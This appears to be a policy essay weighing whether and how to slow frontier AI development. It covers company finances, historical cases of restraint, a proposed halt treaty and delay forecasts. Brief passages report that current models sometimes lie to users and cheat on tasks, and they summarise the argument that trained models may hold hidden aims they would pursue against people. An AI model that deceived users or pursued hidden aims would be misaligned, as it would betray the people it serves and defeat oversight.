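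Anthropic has campaigned for slower progress while signing contracts that assume enormous growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported that the $895.4 billion covers purchases and leases, and that Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for compute. At its third-quarter rate, the company would need about thirteen years of revenue to cover the $895.4 billion alone.

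Anthropic has until 2045 to pay for its infrastructure commitments, but $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total about $68 billion, so Anthropic has to grow or use investors' money to make these payments, even before it covers salaries.

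Larger companies are also stretching their finances. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Governments also have a stake. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. That category includes more than AI, and imported chips reduce the net effect, but no president would want to lose much of that growth before an election.

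These sums make a halt expensive, but they don't commit anybody to a particular pace of research. A company that has leased a data centre must pay for it whether it trains a new model there or serves customers with an old one. The rules described above that reserve compute for customers would not change these contracts, and might help a company pay its bills in the short run. The company would run into trouble later if customers won't pay enough for models that improve slowly. Most of Anthropic's longer-term commitments fall due after 2030, which leaves some time to renegotiate.

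The economic force also varies considerably on its own. The capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, more than twice the later rate, and no government ordered the slowdown. Investors could slow AI further if they lost confidence, whether or not they cared about safety.

### Why leaders might see the danger and continue

It can seem hypocritical for the head of an AI company to warn of catastrophe and then order more chips. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, offers a less personal explanation, in which sensible individual choices add up to a result that everybody regrets. It has five conditions:

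1. Several parties decide independently, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each can hold back or press ahead, and pressing ahead harms the others.
3. Each does better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do.
4. All would be better off if everybody held back than if everybody pressed ahead.
5. Serious obstacles stand in the way of enforcing an agreement.

The third and fourth conditions make this a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. A leader can sincerely believe in the danger and still expect to lose by stopping. Dasdan scores AI as a more severe case than climate change, nuclear weapons or bank runs, although the scores are based on personal judgement.

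The third condition is the doubtful one. Dasdan argues that a developer gains a decisive advantage by accelerating if its rivals hold back, and avoids obsolescence by accelerating if they don't. But the condition fails if the race is a stag hunt, in which each developer does best by holding back as long as the others do too. Dasdan acknowledges this possibility and does not claim to have established the condition for AI in general. In the November 2026 version of the paper, Dasdan also withdraws an earlier claim to have proved that the bad outcome persists, and treats persistence as a hypothesis.

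When the parties meet repeatedly, they can sometimes keep one another in line by threatening to race forever after they catch a cheat. Dasdan works out when this threat is enough:

*G* ≤ *ψ* × *v* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

Here *G* is what a party gains in one round by cheating while the others hold back, and *v* is how much better off it is in a round when everyone holds back than in one when everyone races. The chance that the others detect the cheating is *ψ*, and *δ* is how much weight the party gives the next round relative to this one. If *δ* is 0.9 and the others have a 50% chance of detecting cheating, restraint can hold as long as *G* is no more than 4.5 times *v*. If they have only a 10% chance, restraint can't hold even when *G* is only as large as *v*.

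Nobody has measured these quantities for AI. The formula also assumes another round in which a cheat can be punished. A developer that expected one burst of secret progress to win the race would have little to fear from later rounds. Still, the formula suggests examining the historical record for how much people gave up by holding back and how easily others could see if they didn't.

### Where the premises are weak

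Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is essential. Without Hall, the world would still have got cheap aluminium from Héroult. This suggests that an AI company would change little by quitting alone. But Hall and Héroult were both trying to succeed, and nobody was trying to stop them, so their case doesn't show what would have happened under a rule that bound them both.

People also leave useful inventions unused for a surprisingly long time. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys and built long, well-made roads, but had no carts. Grace notes that Alexander Fleming observed mould killing bacteria in 1928, and that nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. These examples are strong evidence against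 the claim that invention promptly follows opportunity. They give less reason to think AI can be delayed, because neglect explains the delay to penicillin and nobody is neglecting AI.

Grace argues against the second and third premises by listing valuable technologies that people have deliberately held back. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed around 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also lists genetic engineering in people and in food, nuclear energy, geoengineering and several kinds of weapons. Countries with quite different cultures have often adopted similar limits, sometimes without explicit agreement. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

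Grace's list shows that restraint is common, but it is less convincing about technologies that would give their owners an overwhelming advantage. The strep vaccine would have saved many lives, but it would not have enabled one country to conquer another. Grace herself wonders whether some of the weapons on her list "just aren't useful".

Drago thinks Mechanize has made its claim impossible to disprove, because whenever people give up a technology, a determinist can reply that its advantage wasn't decisive. This criticism is a little unfair to Barnett and colleagues, who say in advance that what matters is whether a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage and has no substitute. But very few technologies meet both conditions, so their law of history is based on a tiny sample.

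Nuclear weapons are the best example in that sample, but the record is more mixed than the argument implies. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine countries have them today. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Germany and Japan could have built their own but rely on American protection instead, so an alliance can serve as a substitute even where no other weapon can.

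The conclusion that effort changes little is the weakest part of the argument. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before either could compete with coal, and helped to make them cheap. Drago calls this differential technological development, speeding up safer or more useful technologies relative to dangerous ones. People have also steered AI by accelerating it. Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and rich donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI when it was a non-profit. If such choices sped up AI's development, different ones could have delayed it.

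Mechanize behaves as if this were true. Drago asks why anyone needs to recruit engineers for something inevitable. The founders answer that they want to bring about sooner what would happen anyway, but in saying so they concede that people can affect the timing.

AI also has a bottleneck that the telephone didn't. Carlsmith sees significant leverage in the very specific supply chain for frontier AI compute. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the patterns on the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply far more easily than nineteenth-century Britain could search every traveller for loom drawings. This leverage shrinks as chips accumulate, other countries learn to make them, and better training methods get more out of each one.

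### Eight attempts at restraint

The following cases are a small sample of famous episodes, and they include successes, failures and several that are hard to classify. The sample cannot include undiscovered cheating, and it is likely to miss technologies that everybody ignored, because these tend to leave no record.

| Case | Did restraint hold, and for how long? | What did people give up? | How easily could others see cheating? |
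|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Yes: a voluntary halt of about seven months, then safety rules | Little, mostly some time | Fairly easily, because scientists wanted to publish |
| Nuclear power | In some countries, for decades | A lot of electricity, which other fuels could supply | Very easily |
| Human germline editing | Mostly, with a breach that came to light in 2018 | Little so far | With difficulty, unless somebody announced it |
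| Genetically modified crops in Europe | Largely, since the late 1990s | Some gains for farmers, though not imported feed | Easily, by testing plants |
| Solar geoengineering | So far, at any scale that would affect the climate | A possible way of cooling the planet | Easily at a useful scale |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Mostly, from 1972 to 2002 | Missile defences of doubtful value | Easily for large sites, by satellite |
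| Baruch Plan, 1946 | It never began | America's bombs and the Soviet bomb project | Only with intrusive inspections |
| Biological weapons ban, from 1972 | Not in the Soviet Union, which cheated for about two decades | Weapons that America thought it could do without | With great difficulty |

AI researchers most like to cite the 1974 halt to some genetic engineering experiments, which was one of the easiest cases of steering a technology. In July of that year the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, such as those giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with safety rules matched to the danger of each experiment. Regulators relaxed many of these rules over the following years as the feared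 accidents did not happen.

Commercial rivalry soon tested those rules. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the authorities had certified it. The team later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material. By then biologists had started companies and expected to make money, but they still mostly worked within the rules, which let them continue their research.

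Restraint on editing human embryos has lasted longer. Dozens of countries prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, although no treaty binds the whole world. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. As with cloning, a country that allowed the practice would wait decades for any competitive benefit. Parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually screen embryos instead. American start-ups have since raised money to work on embryo editing, so this restraint may not last.

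Restraint spread unevenly with nuclear power, as it did with modified crops. American utilities cancelled more than a hundred planned reactors, at least as much because of high costs and weak demand as because of fear of accidents. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, while France kept building and still gets most of its electricity from them. Nobody prevented nuclear power, but the world has far less of it than planners in 1970 expected. A determinist who predicted only that reactors would exist would have missed most of what mattered about them.

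The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. The World Trade Organization ruled against the delay in 2006, but most European farmers still don't grow them. They do feed their animals imported soya, much of it genetically modified. A country that restricted AI training could similarly buy AI services from abroad. It would keep much of the economic benefit but have little say over how safely foreign developers built the models.

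Geoengineering might be cheap enough that many governments could afford to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, yet none has done it on a scale that would affect the climate. Researchers at Harvard abandoned even a small outdoor experiment after opposition that included the Sámi people of northern Scandinavia. But a country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone and be blamed for droughts. Since it would gain no advantage over its rivals, the long restraint is weak evidence that AI's course can be steered.

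The arms-control cases are closer to the problem of steering AI. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's nuclear missiles, so that neither would be tempted to strike first and rely on its defences to stop the retaliation. Each could see by satellite most of what the other was building. In 1983 the Americans spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty didn't allow one, and the Soviets eventually admitted the violation and took it down. Neither side gave up much, since the defences didn't work very well. The United States shut its only permitted site within months of completing it. It withdrew from the treaty in 2002, when its leaders wanted defences against smaller states and no longer feared Moscow as much.

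Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, asked for much more in 1946. Under his plan, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and no country could veto punishment for violations. America would give up its bombs once these controls were in place, but the Soviet government wanted America to destroy them first. Both sides had reasons to fear taking the first step, and Stalin might have rejected any version, because his own bomb project was well under way. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

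The biological weapons ban had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it until defectors described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

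However, the Soviet breach did not restart an open biological arms race. President Nixon had renounced these weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, and the United States kept to that decision despite its suspicions. It already had nuclear weapons and didn't think it needed biological ones, so it gave up little by keeping its word, and a party in that position can do so even when it suspects others of cheating.

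In these cases, what people gave up mattered more than how well they could monitor one another. Nuclear reactors are easy to see, but France still built them. Visibility mattered most when rivals could gain by cheating, as with the Krasnoyarsk radar. None of the eight cases involved rival powers giving up for long a weapon or an industry that they considered decisive and could not replace.

### What AI shares with the cases

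Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and finds it less favourable for agreement on most of eight dimensions. Military planners and businesses both want AI, and the same model often serves both. Building the best model also brings prestige, unlike using nerve gas, which brings disgrace. Dasdan sees no close substitute for AI and expects less time to act. Large-scale use of chemical weapons began in 1915, and a comprehensive ban followed in 1993. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, but an agreement on AI would have to come before a disaster.

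Most of this comparison is right, but whether a country has substitutes depends on what it gives up. No country could replace AI as a whole, but one that only delayed the next frontier model would still have today's models, which are already very useful, and narrower tools for medicine or engineering. That is a much smaller sacrifice than Baruch's plan required, though it could still be too much for a government that expects the next model to decide a war.

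Cheating on an AI agreement would be harder for outsiders to see than cheating on missile defence, but easier than cheating on biological weapons. Dasdan grants that large-scale training depends on specialised chips and data centres that outsiders can partly observe. A new data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips is hard to hide, but outsiders cannot tell whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a more dangerous model, just as analysts could not tell a Soviet vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory by satellite. An agreement to limit the number of data centres would therefore be much easier to check than one about the research inside them, unless inspectors could go in and examine the records.

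AI also differs from most of these cases because the builder could be among the first victims. A country with a bomb had more to fear from other countries' bombs than from its own. The biologists of 1974 were more like AI developers, since an accident would have started in their own laboratories, and they stopped voluntarily. But they were giving up only months of work, while today's AI companies have shareholders, debts and hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts.

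Barnett and colleagues' argument is strongest on whether powerful AI ever arrives. People who want a permanent ban are asking rival powers to forgo something that many of those powers consider decisive, and there is no clear historical precedent for that. Supporters of a ban therefore can't rely on Asilomar or human cloning to show that it would hold. But the lack of precedent doesn't prove that a ban would fail, since few technologies have threatened to kill the people who built them, and a ban on AI could be the first of its kind.

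Their argument is much weaker as a case that nobody can affect *when* AI arrives. They concede that delay is possible, and opposition or regulation has held other technologies back for years or decades. AI would probably be delayed for less time, because more people are trying harder to build it. The Soviet Union, with the help of spies, tested its own atomic bomb only four years after Hiroshima.

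The argument has very little force when applied to who builds AI and under what safeguards. A company that pays for an expensive safeguard alone is at a competitive disadvantage, but the disadvantage is much smaller when every competitor has to pay. Even if nuclear reactors were bound to appear, people still had to decide how to build them. French engineers put theirs inside strong containment buildings, while Soviet engineers built the Chernobyl reactor without one.

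## The case that only a halt is enough, and the case against slowing at all

Engineers could design strong containment buildings because they understood how a reactor might fail. People who want to halt AI development think nobody understands superintelligence nearly that well. If they are right, a law could require every company to make superintelligence safe, but no company would know how to comply.

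Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the problem for about two decades. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques".

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training rewards a model for behaving well but doesn't let anybody choose the aims it ends up with. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar contains energy. People then invented sweeteners that contain almost none. A model trained to please its users could end up with aims that only happened to please them during training. If it became much cleverer than people, it could pursue those aims at their expense. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but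 the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

The argument makes a stronger case that this could happen than that it almost certainly would. Today's models sometimes lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts, so current methods don't give reliable control. But that doesn't settle how a more capable model trained with better methods would behave.

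The case for a halt doesn't require near certainty of extinction, though. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four of Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues at MIRI call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They point out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

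### Why halt advocates reject the alternatives

A careful company still builds superintelligence, and if the company doesn't know how to control it, a six-week delay leaves nearly the same problem. Lifland doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping with the research. Amodei believes that safe AI is possible and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Halt advocates fear that the evidence needed to change his mind could arrive too late.

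A conditional pause is meant to solve this by waiting for a danger sign. The essay *AI pause the case for ASAP* disputes the usual reasons for waiting: that researchers would have better models to study during a later pause, that the public will tolerate only so much pausing, that people will turn against AI safety if nothing terrible happens, and that today's models aren't dangerous yet. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Stopping before that point is also much easier, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones.

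AI companies hope that AI will do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues respond that early models may not be able to solve the problem quickly, while models capable enough to solve it may be too dangerous to rely on. This is a serious difficulty, but the plan could still work if some models are capable enough to help and still weak enough to supervise. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible enough that using such models for safety research is the best use of any time gained through restraint.

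Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the time to make people more intelligent, and leave the problem to researchers smarter than today's geniuses. Carlsmith expects most versions of this to take more than a decade. The enhanced researchers might also seek power for themselves, and they would probably have to experiment on real AI systems eventually.

### What the 2025 statement asks for

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban that would end only with both scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that it calls for a global ban rather than a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

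In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute included unemployment, lost civil liberties, threats to national security and extinction among its reasons. This range of reasons helped bring together people who agree on little else. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the letter's signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right. A reader of plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about the letter, quoted a poll in which 64% of people opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

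The two conditions for lifting the ban are separate, so the public could keep it in place even if every expert were satisfied. The statement also does not define a consensus. Experts disagree so widely about losing control of AI that a demanding definition could make the ban permanent. Carlsmith thinks some advocates of restraint set the standard too high when they ask for something like a formal proof of safety, because the world faces other dangers while it waits.

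### What a halt would need in practice

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that sets out the demand as specific rules. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, which other powerful countries could join later. Nobody could train a model using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level at which California's proposed speed limit would begin to apply. Training that used between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow.

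To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips by following sales records, looking for unusual electricity use, and relying on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They would also track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips.

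The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues say they regret but consider necessary. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years somebody could match the largest model the treaty now permits without using enough computation to require monitoring. Progress can also jump without warning, as it did when the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and spying.

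Countries that refused to join would face restrictions on buying chips, then sanctions, and finally efforts to disrupt their AI projects. The ban could last for decades. The conditions for ending it might include a years-long record of success in alignment research, strong protection against misuse, and a single cautious project that the whole world could monitor.

Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed treaty would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, hurting financial markets and possibly exposing secrets to inspectors. They also say the political will doesn't exist yet, and suggest building up to the full treaty from smaller steps.

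Milder measures are more feasible today. Congress could cap research compute without China's agreement, and auditors would have to visit only a few companies. But a domestic slowdown can't provide the many years that halt advocates think are necessary. Making it last that long without falling behind China would require an international agreement and many of the same inspections as a halt. A ban might even be easier to check inside a data centre than a cap, because inspectors would mostly have to distinguish training from ordinary use, rather than decide whether each project counted as safety research.

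The treaty is also becoming harder to carry out. Its design assumes that governments act before AI can do a substantial part of AI research. If existing models can already help discover better training methods, governments would also need to restrict what people do with those models, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more invasive. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up such research.

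### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project now supports a halt even before a treaty is agreed. On 1 December 2026, Lifland wrote that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. In this plan, the American government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, perhaps under MIRI's treaty or the AI Futures Project's own Plan A.

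If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. This plan differs significantly from Yudkowsky and Soares's position because it accepts that a government might eventually have to build dangerous AI to stop a rival from building it first.

The plan's weakness is that negotiators have to decide when talks have failed. China could keep talking while it caught up, and American companies would claim from the first week that it was doing so. Pausing first would be a convincing signal because it requires a sacrifice, but it would use up part of the lead that Lifland's fallback depends on.

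Replying to Scott Alexander's arguments against unilateral pauses, Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a leading company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. The company could define the pause around its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. Irving also doubts that a promise to pause if others do would be easier for companies, because keeping it would mean acting on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do.

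### The case for not slowing down

About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could cure most diseases, even a short delay might mean millions more deaths, and a decade's delay could mean hundreds of millions. Waiting would harm people with fatal illnesses, though supporters of a halt often talk as though it would harm no one.

But those deaths are less than 1% of humanity. Even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death that year, a one-year delay that cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point would, on average, save more living people than would die because of it. The treaty would also let people use existing models and build narrow ones, so some medical progress would continue. The objection is therefore strongest against a long halt during which researchers learn little.

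Some opponents of a halt think it would mean superintelligence is never built. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be difficult to restart, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period in which money and interest disappear. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The fear about investment is reasonable, but wolajacy accepts that chips would keep improving without the surge, which suggests a long delay rather than permanent abandonment.

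However, governments could extend a temporary halt repeatedly. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* compares this with Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, is baffled by the worry that a halt could become permanent. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. Germany shows that people may remember a technology and still not want it, but other countries kept their reactors, and a worldwide ban on AI would last only if no country changed its mind.

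Another objection is that developers learn how to make AI safe by building it. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and much of their work was theoretical. Safety and capabilities research also overlap, so it is hard to advance one while freezing the other. This is a good argument against having stopped in 2019, but it is less persuasive now that researchers have powerful models they barely understand and could study for years. The remaining disagreement is whether lessons from those models would apply to superintelligence. Building gradually is valuable if they would, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a decisive failure would leave no chance to try again, practice on weaker systems may give false confidence.

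### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, suspects the companies' motives. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". He later called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

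The charge is plausible for a system of licences and mandatory tests, because a rich company can afford lawyers and auditors that a new competitor can't. It is weaker against a cap on research compute that applies only to the largest developers, since smaller rivals would be exempt. A ban on large training runs could protect the incumbents most, because they would keep their best models and nobody could train a better one. Karpf shares Sacks's suspicion of self-interest but draws the opposite conclusion, that leaving the companies to race unregulated is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

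Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability, which makes them pay for harm their products cause. The threat of paying could prevent many ordinary accidents. But it does less to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the company owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

The economist Robin Hanson also prefers liability to a pause. In *AI pause regs look risky*, he argues that we have little reason to expect dramatic progress in controlling AI soon, so rules that stay in force until regulators stop worrying could last a very long time. He also estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year. More companies and countries can therefore afford powerful AI each year, and regulators would have to control a growing number of them to limit the same danger.

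Hanson's first point overlooks a benefit of slowing down that doesn't depend on a breakthrough. Companies in a hurry make avoidable mistakes, and with more time they could apply the safety methods they already have. His second point is harder to answer. A halt that stopped research might slow the fall in costs, but only by extending government control to research, which is what Hanson fears. He also thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone soon and would value a successful AI civilisation even without humans, so he has less reason than most people to accept such control.

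### How well-meant restraint could do harm

Carlsmith takes the risk of extinction seriously and supports restraint, but thinks some kinds of restraint could make the world worse. He worries most about concentrated power. A national regulator can approve AI models without controlling any, just as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without building them. No international body is equally neutral. To get a new model approved, the United States might have to reveal its most valuable methods to inspectors who could pass them to China.

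Governments could avoid this by pooling their work in one international project, or one country could become powerful enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Either arrangement could put the world's most capable AI under the control of a few people. The surveillance needed to rule out secret research everywhere would be frightening in itself.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a strong argument against the assumption that unregulated development keeps power dispersed. But the treaty only postpones part of the problem, since one of its suggested conditions for resuming is a single, globally monitored project, and whoever ran it could also hold concentrated power.

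Restraint could also help authoritarian states. An agreement could in principle freeze every country in its current position, but Carlsmith expects democracies to lose some of their lead in practice if they regulate themselves more strictly or share their methods. He thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. A related fear is that restraint mainly slows the careful developers. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* considers this fear less convincing than it was a year or two ago, because Anthropic has taken the lead and concern about China overtaking the United States has eased somewhat.

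Badly designed rules could fail to make anyone safer and turn the public against better rules later. Grace thinks her colleagues worry too much about this, because the harm from regulating AI too heavily is tiny compared with the harm from failing to stop a dangerous system. Her comparison is right if heavy regulation only causes delay, but it leaves out the possibility that a failed attempt uses up the political support for a second one, or that the power enforcing the rules becomes a tyranny.

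These costs fall differently on a worldwide halt and on pacing by one country:

| Possible cost | Worldwide halt | Speed limit in one country |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of stronger AI arrive later | Yes, possibly by decades | Yes, probably by months or a few years |
| An international enforcer gains dangerous power | Yes | No |
| Governments have to police research everywhere | Yes, if the halt is to last | No |
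| Development becomes hard to restart | Yes | Hardly, because it continues |
| Authoritarian rivals gain ground | Only if they cheat or refuse to join | Yes, if they don't slow down too |
| The public turns against AI regulation | Yes, especially if the economy suffers | Yes, but probably less |
| People wait longer for AI that could reduce other dangers, such as pandemics | Yes | Yes, but for less time |

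Pacing would have the drawbacks in the second and third rows if countries tried to enforce it on one another for many years. A halt by the United States alone would avoid both, but it would let rivals gain more ground than pacing would.

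## How much time a slowdown would buy, and what the time is worth

Those drawbacks are worth accepting only if a slowdown gains useful time, and a rule usually gains less time than its length suggests. Anthropic, for example, has put off pretraining its next model for at least six weeks. Lifland calculates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers are still running experiments during the delay, and they can use what they learn when they train the model.

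### The forecasts and what they assume

The AI Futures Project makes these estimates with a mathematical model of recursive self-improvement. Better training methods give a company more capable AI from the same compute, and that AI speeds up the search for better methods. But good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the model, a waiting period leaves researchers with older AI, and a cap leaves them with fewer experiments and smaller training runs.

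Lifland estimated the effect of Amodei's proposed waiting period and of the shorter one that Anthropic is trying:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A cap on capabilities research would gain more time. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting this research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. The intelligence explosion is the burst of progress they expect once AI takes over AI research.

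The figures in the table are medians of very wide ranges. Those for 60 to 90 days are generous because they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even California's proposed speed limit wouldn't start until April. Amodei would apply the rule only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might be able to avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

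### Why a waiting period delays AI by less than its length

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each generation of models takes 12 units of research and a company starts out doing one unit a month. Each new model doubles the speed of research, and the first has just arrived. Without a rule, the company now does two units a month and finishes the second model in six months, the third in three more, and so on. Under a waiting period of 2.5 months, it has to keep using the previous model for that long after each new one arrives.

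| Model | Months at full speed | Months with the wait | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 6 | 7.25 | 1.25 |
| Third | 3 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Fifth | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Total | 11.25 | 15.75 | 4.5 |

The four waits total ten months but delay the fifth model by only 4.5 months. Research continues at half the speed during a wait, so the company loses only about half the time. If a new model made research only 10% faster, the company would lose about a week from a wait of 2.5 months.

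The added delay shrinks once a generation takes less time than the wait. The company finishes the fifth model before the rule lets it use the fourth, so it loses only about three weeks. But those three weeks double the time the fifth model takes, whereas the first wait makes the second model only 21% slower. A fixed waiting period therefore adds less time to the later generations, which people fear most, but slows them by a larger proportion.

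In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day trial is absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had described Amodei's original plan as slowing to 50, and now thinks he should have written 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if each wait delayed development by the full 14 days, six of them would add just 84 days.

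Lifland expects a much smaller delay than that but still calls it "non-negligible", partly because Anthropic will get practice at following such a rule. This practice is probably the best argument for the trial. Nobody has much experience deciding which uses of a new model count as research on the next one, and a company can learn this in two weeks as well as in ninety days.

### How much a cut in compute slows progress

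In a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model, a tenfold cut in a company's research compute slows progress about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The cut falls equally on experiments, AI agents and training runs. Progress slows tenfold at first, because the company can do only a tenth as much training. It then partly recovers, because researchers keep finding better methods and apply them to all later training.

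How far it recovers depends on how quickly good ideas run out. To reach the same capability with a tenth of the chips, the company needs better software, so it has to find some of the harder ideas sooner. If the cut slows the search for better methods by a factor *f*, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the overall slowdown is:

*N* = (*f* × 10^*β*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

If ideas never get harder to find (*β* = 0), progress slows only by a factor of *f*. If they get harder to find very quickly, it slows by a factor of nearly ten. With the illustrative values *f* = 4 and *β* = 1, it slows by a factor of 6.3.

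Under the formula given above for research caps, a tenfold cut would slow progress by a factor of only 2.8. But that formula covers software alone and holds labour constant, whereas a real cut would also shrink training runs and leave fewer AI agents at work. The sixfold estimate may be a little low, because it assumes that a company never has to train a model from scratch. However, the median falls to about fivefold if the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding. All these cuts are deeper than the 15% cap, which would reduce a company's research compute by a factor of about 4.4 if the company now uses 66% of its compute for research.

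There is some evidence that researchers can manage with less compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. Among the improvements that needed a lot of compute, the requirement doubled every year, but he still concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. A cap might do more to hold back ideas that work only at a large scale. For instance, researchers couldn't have got much out of today's reasoning methods with a model the size of GPT-2.

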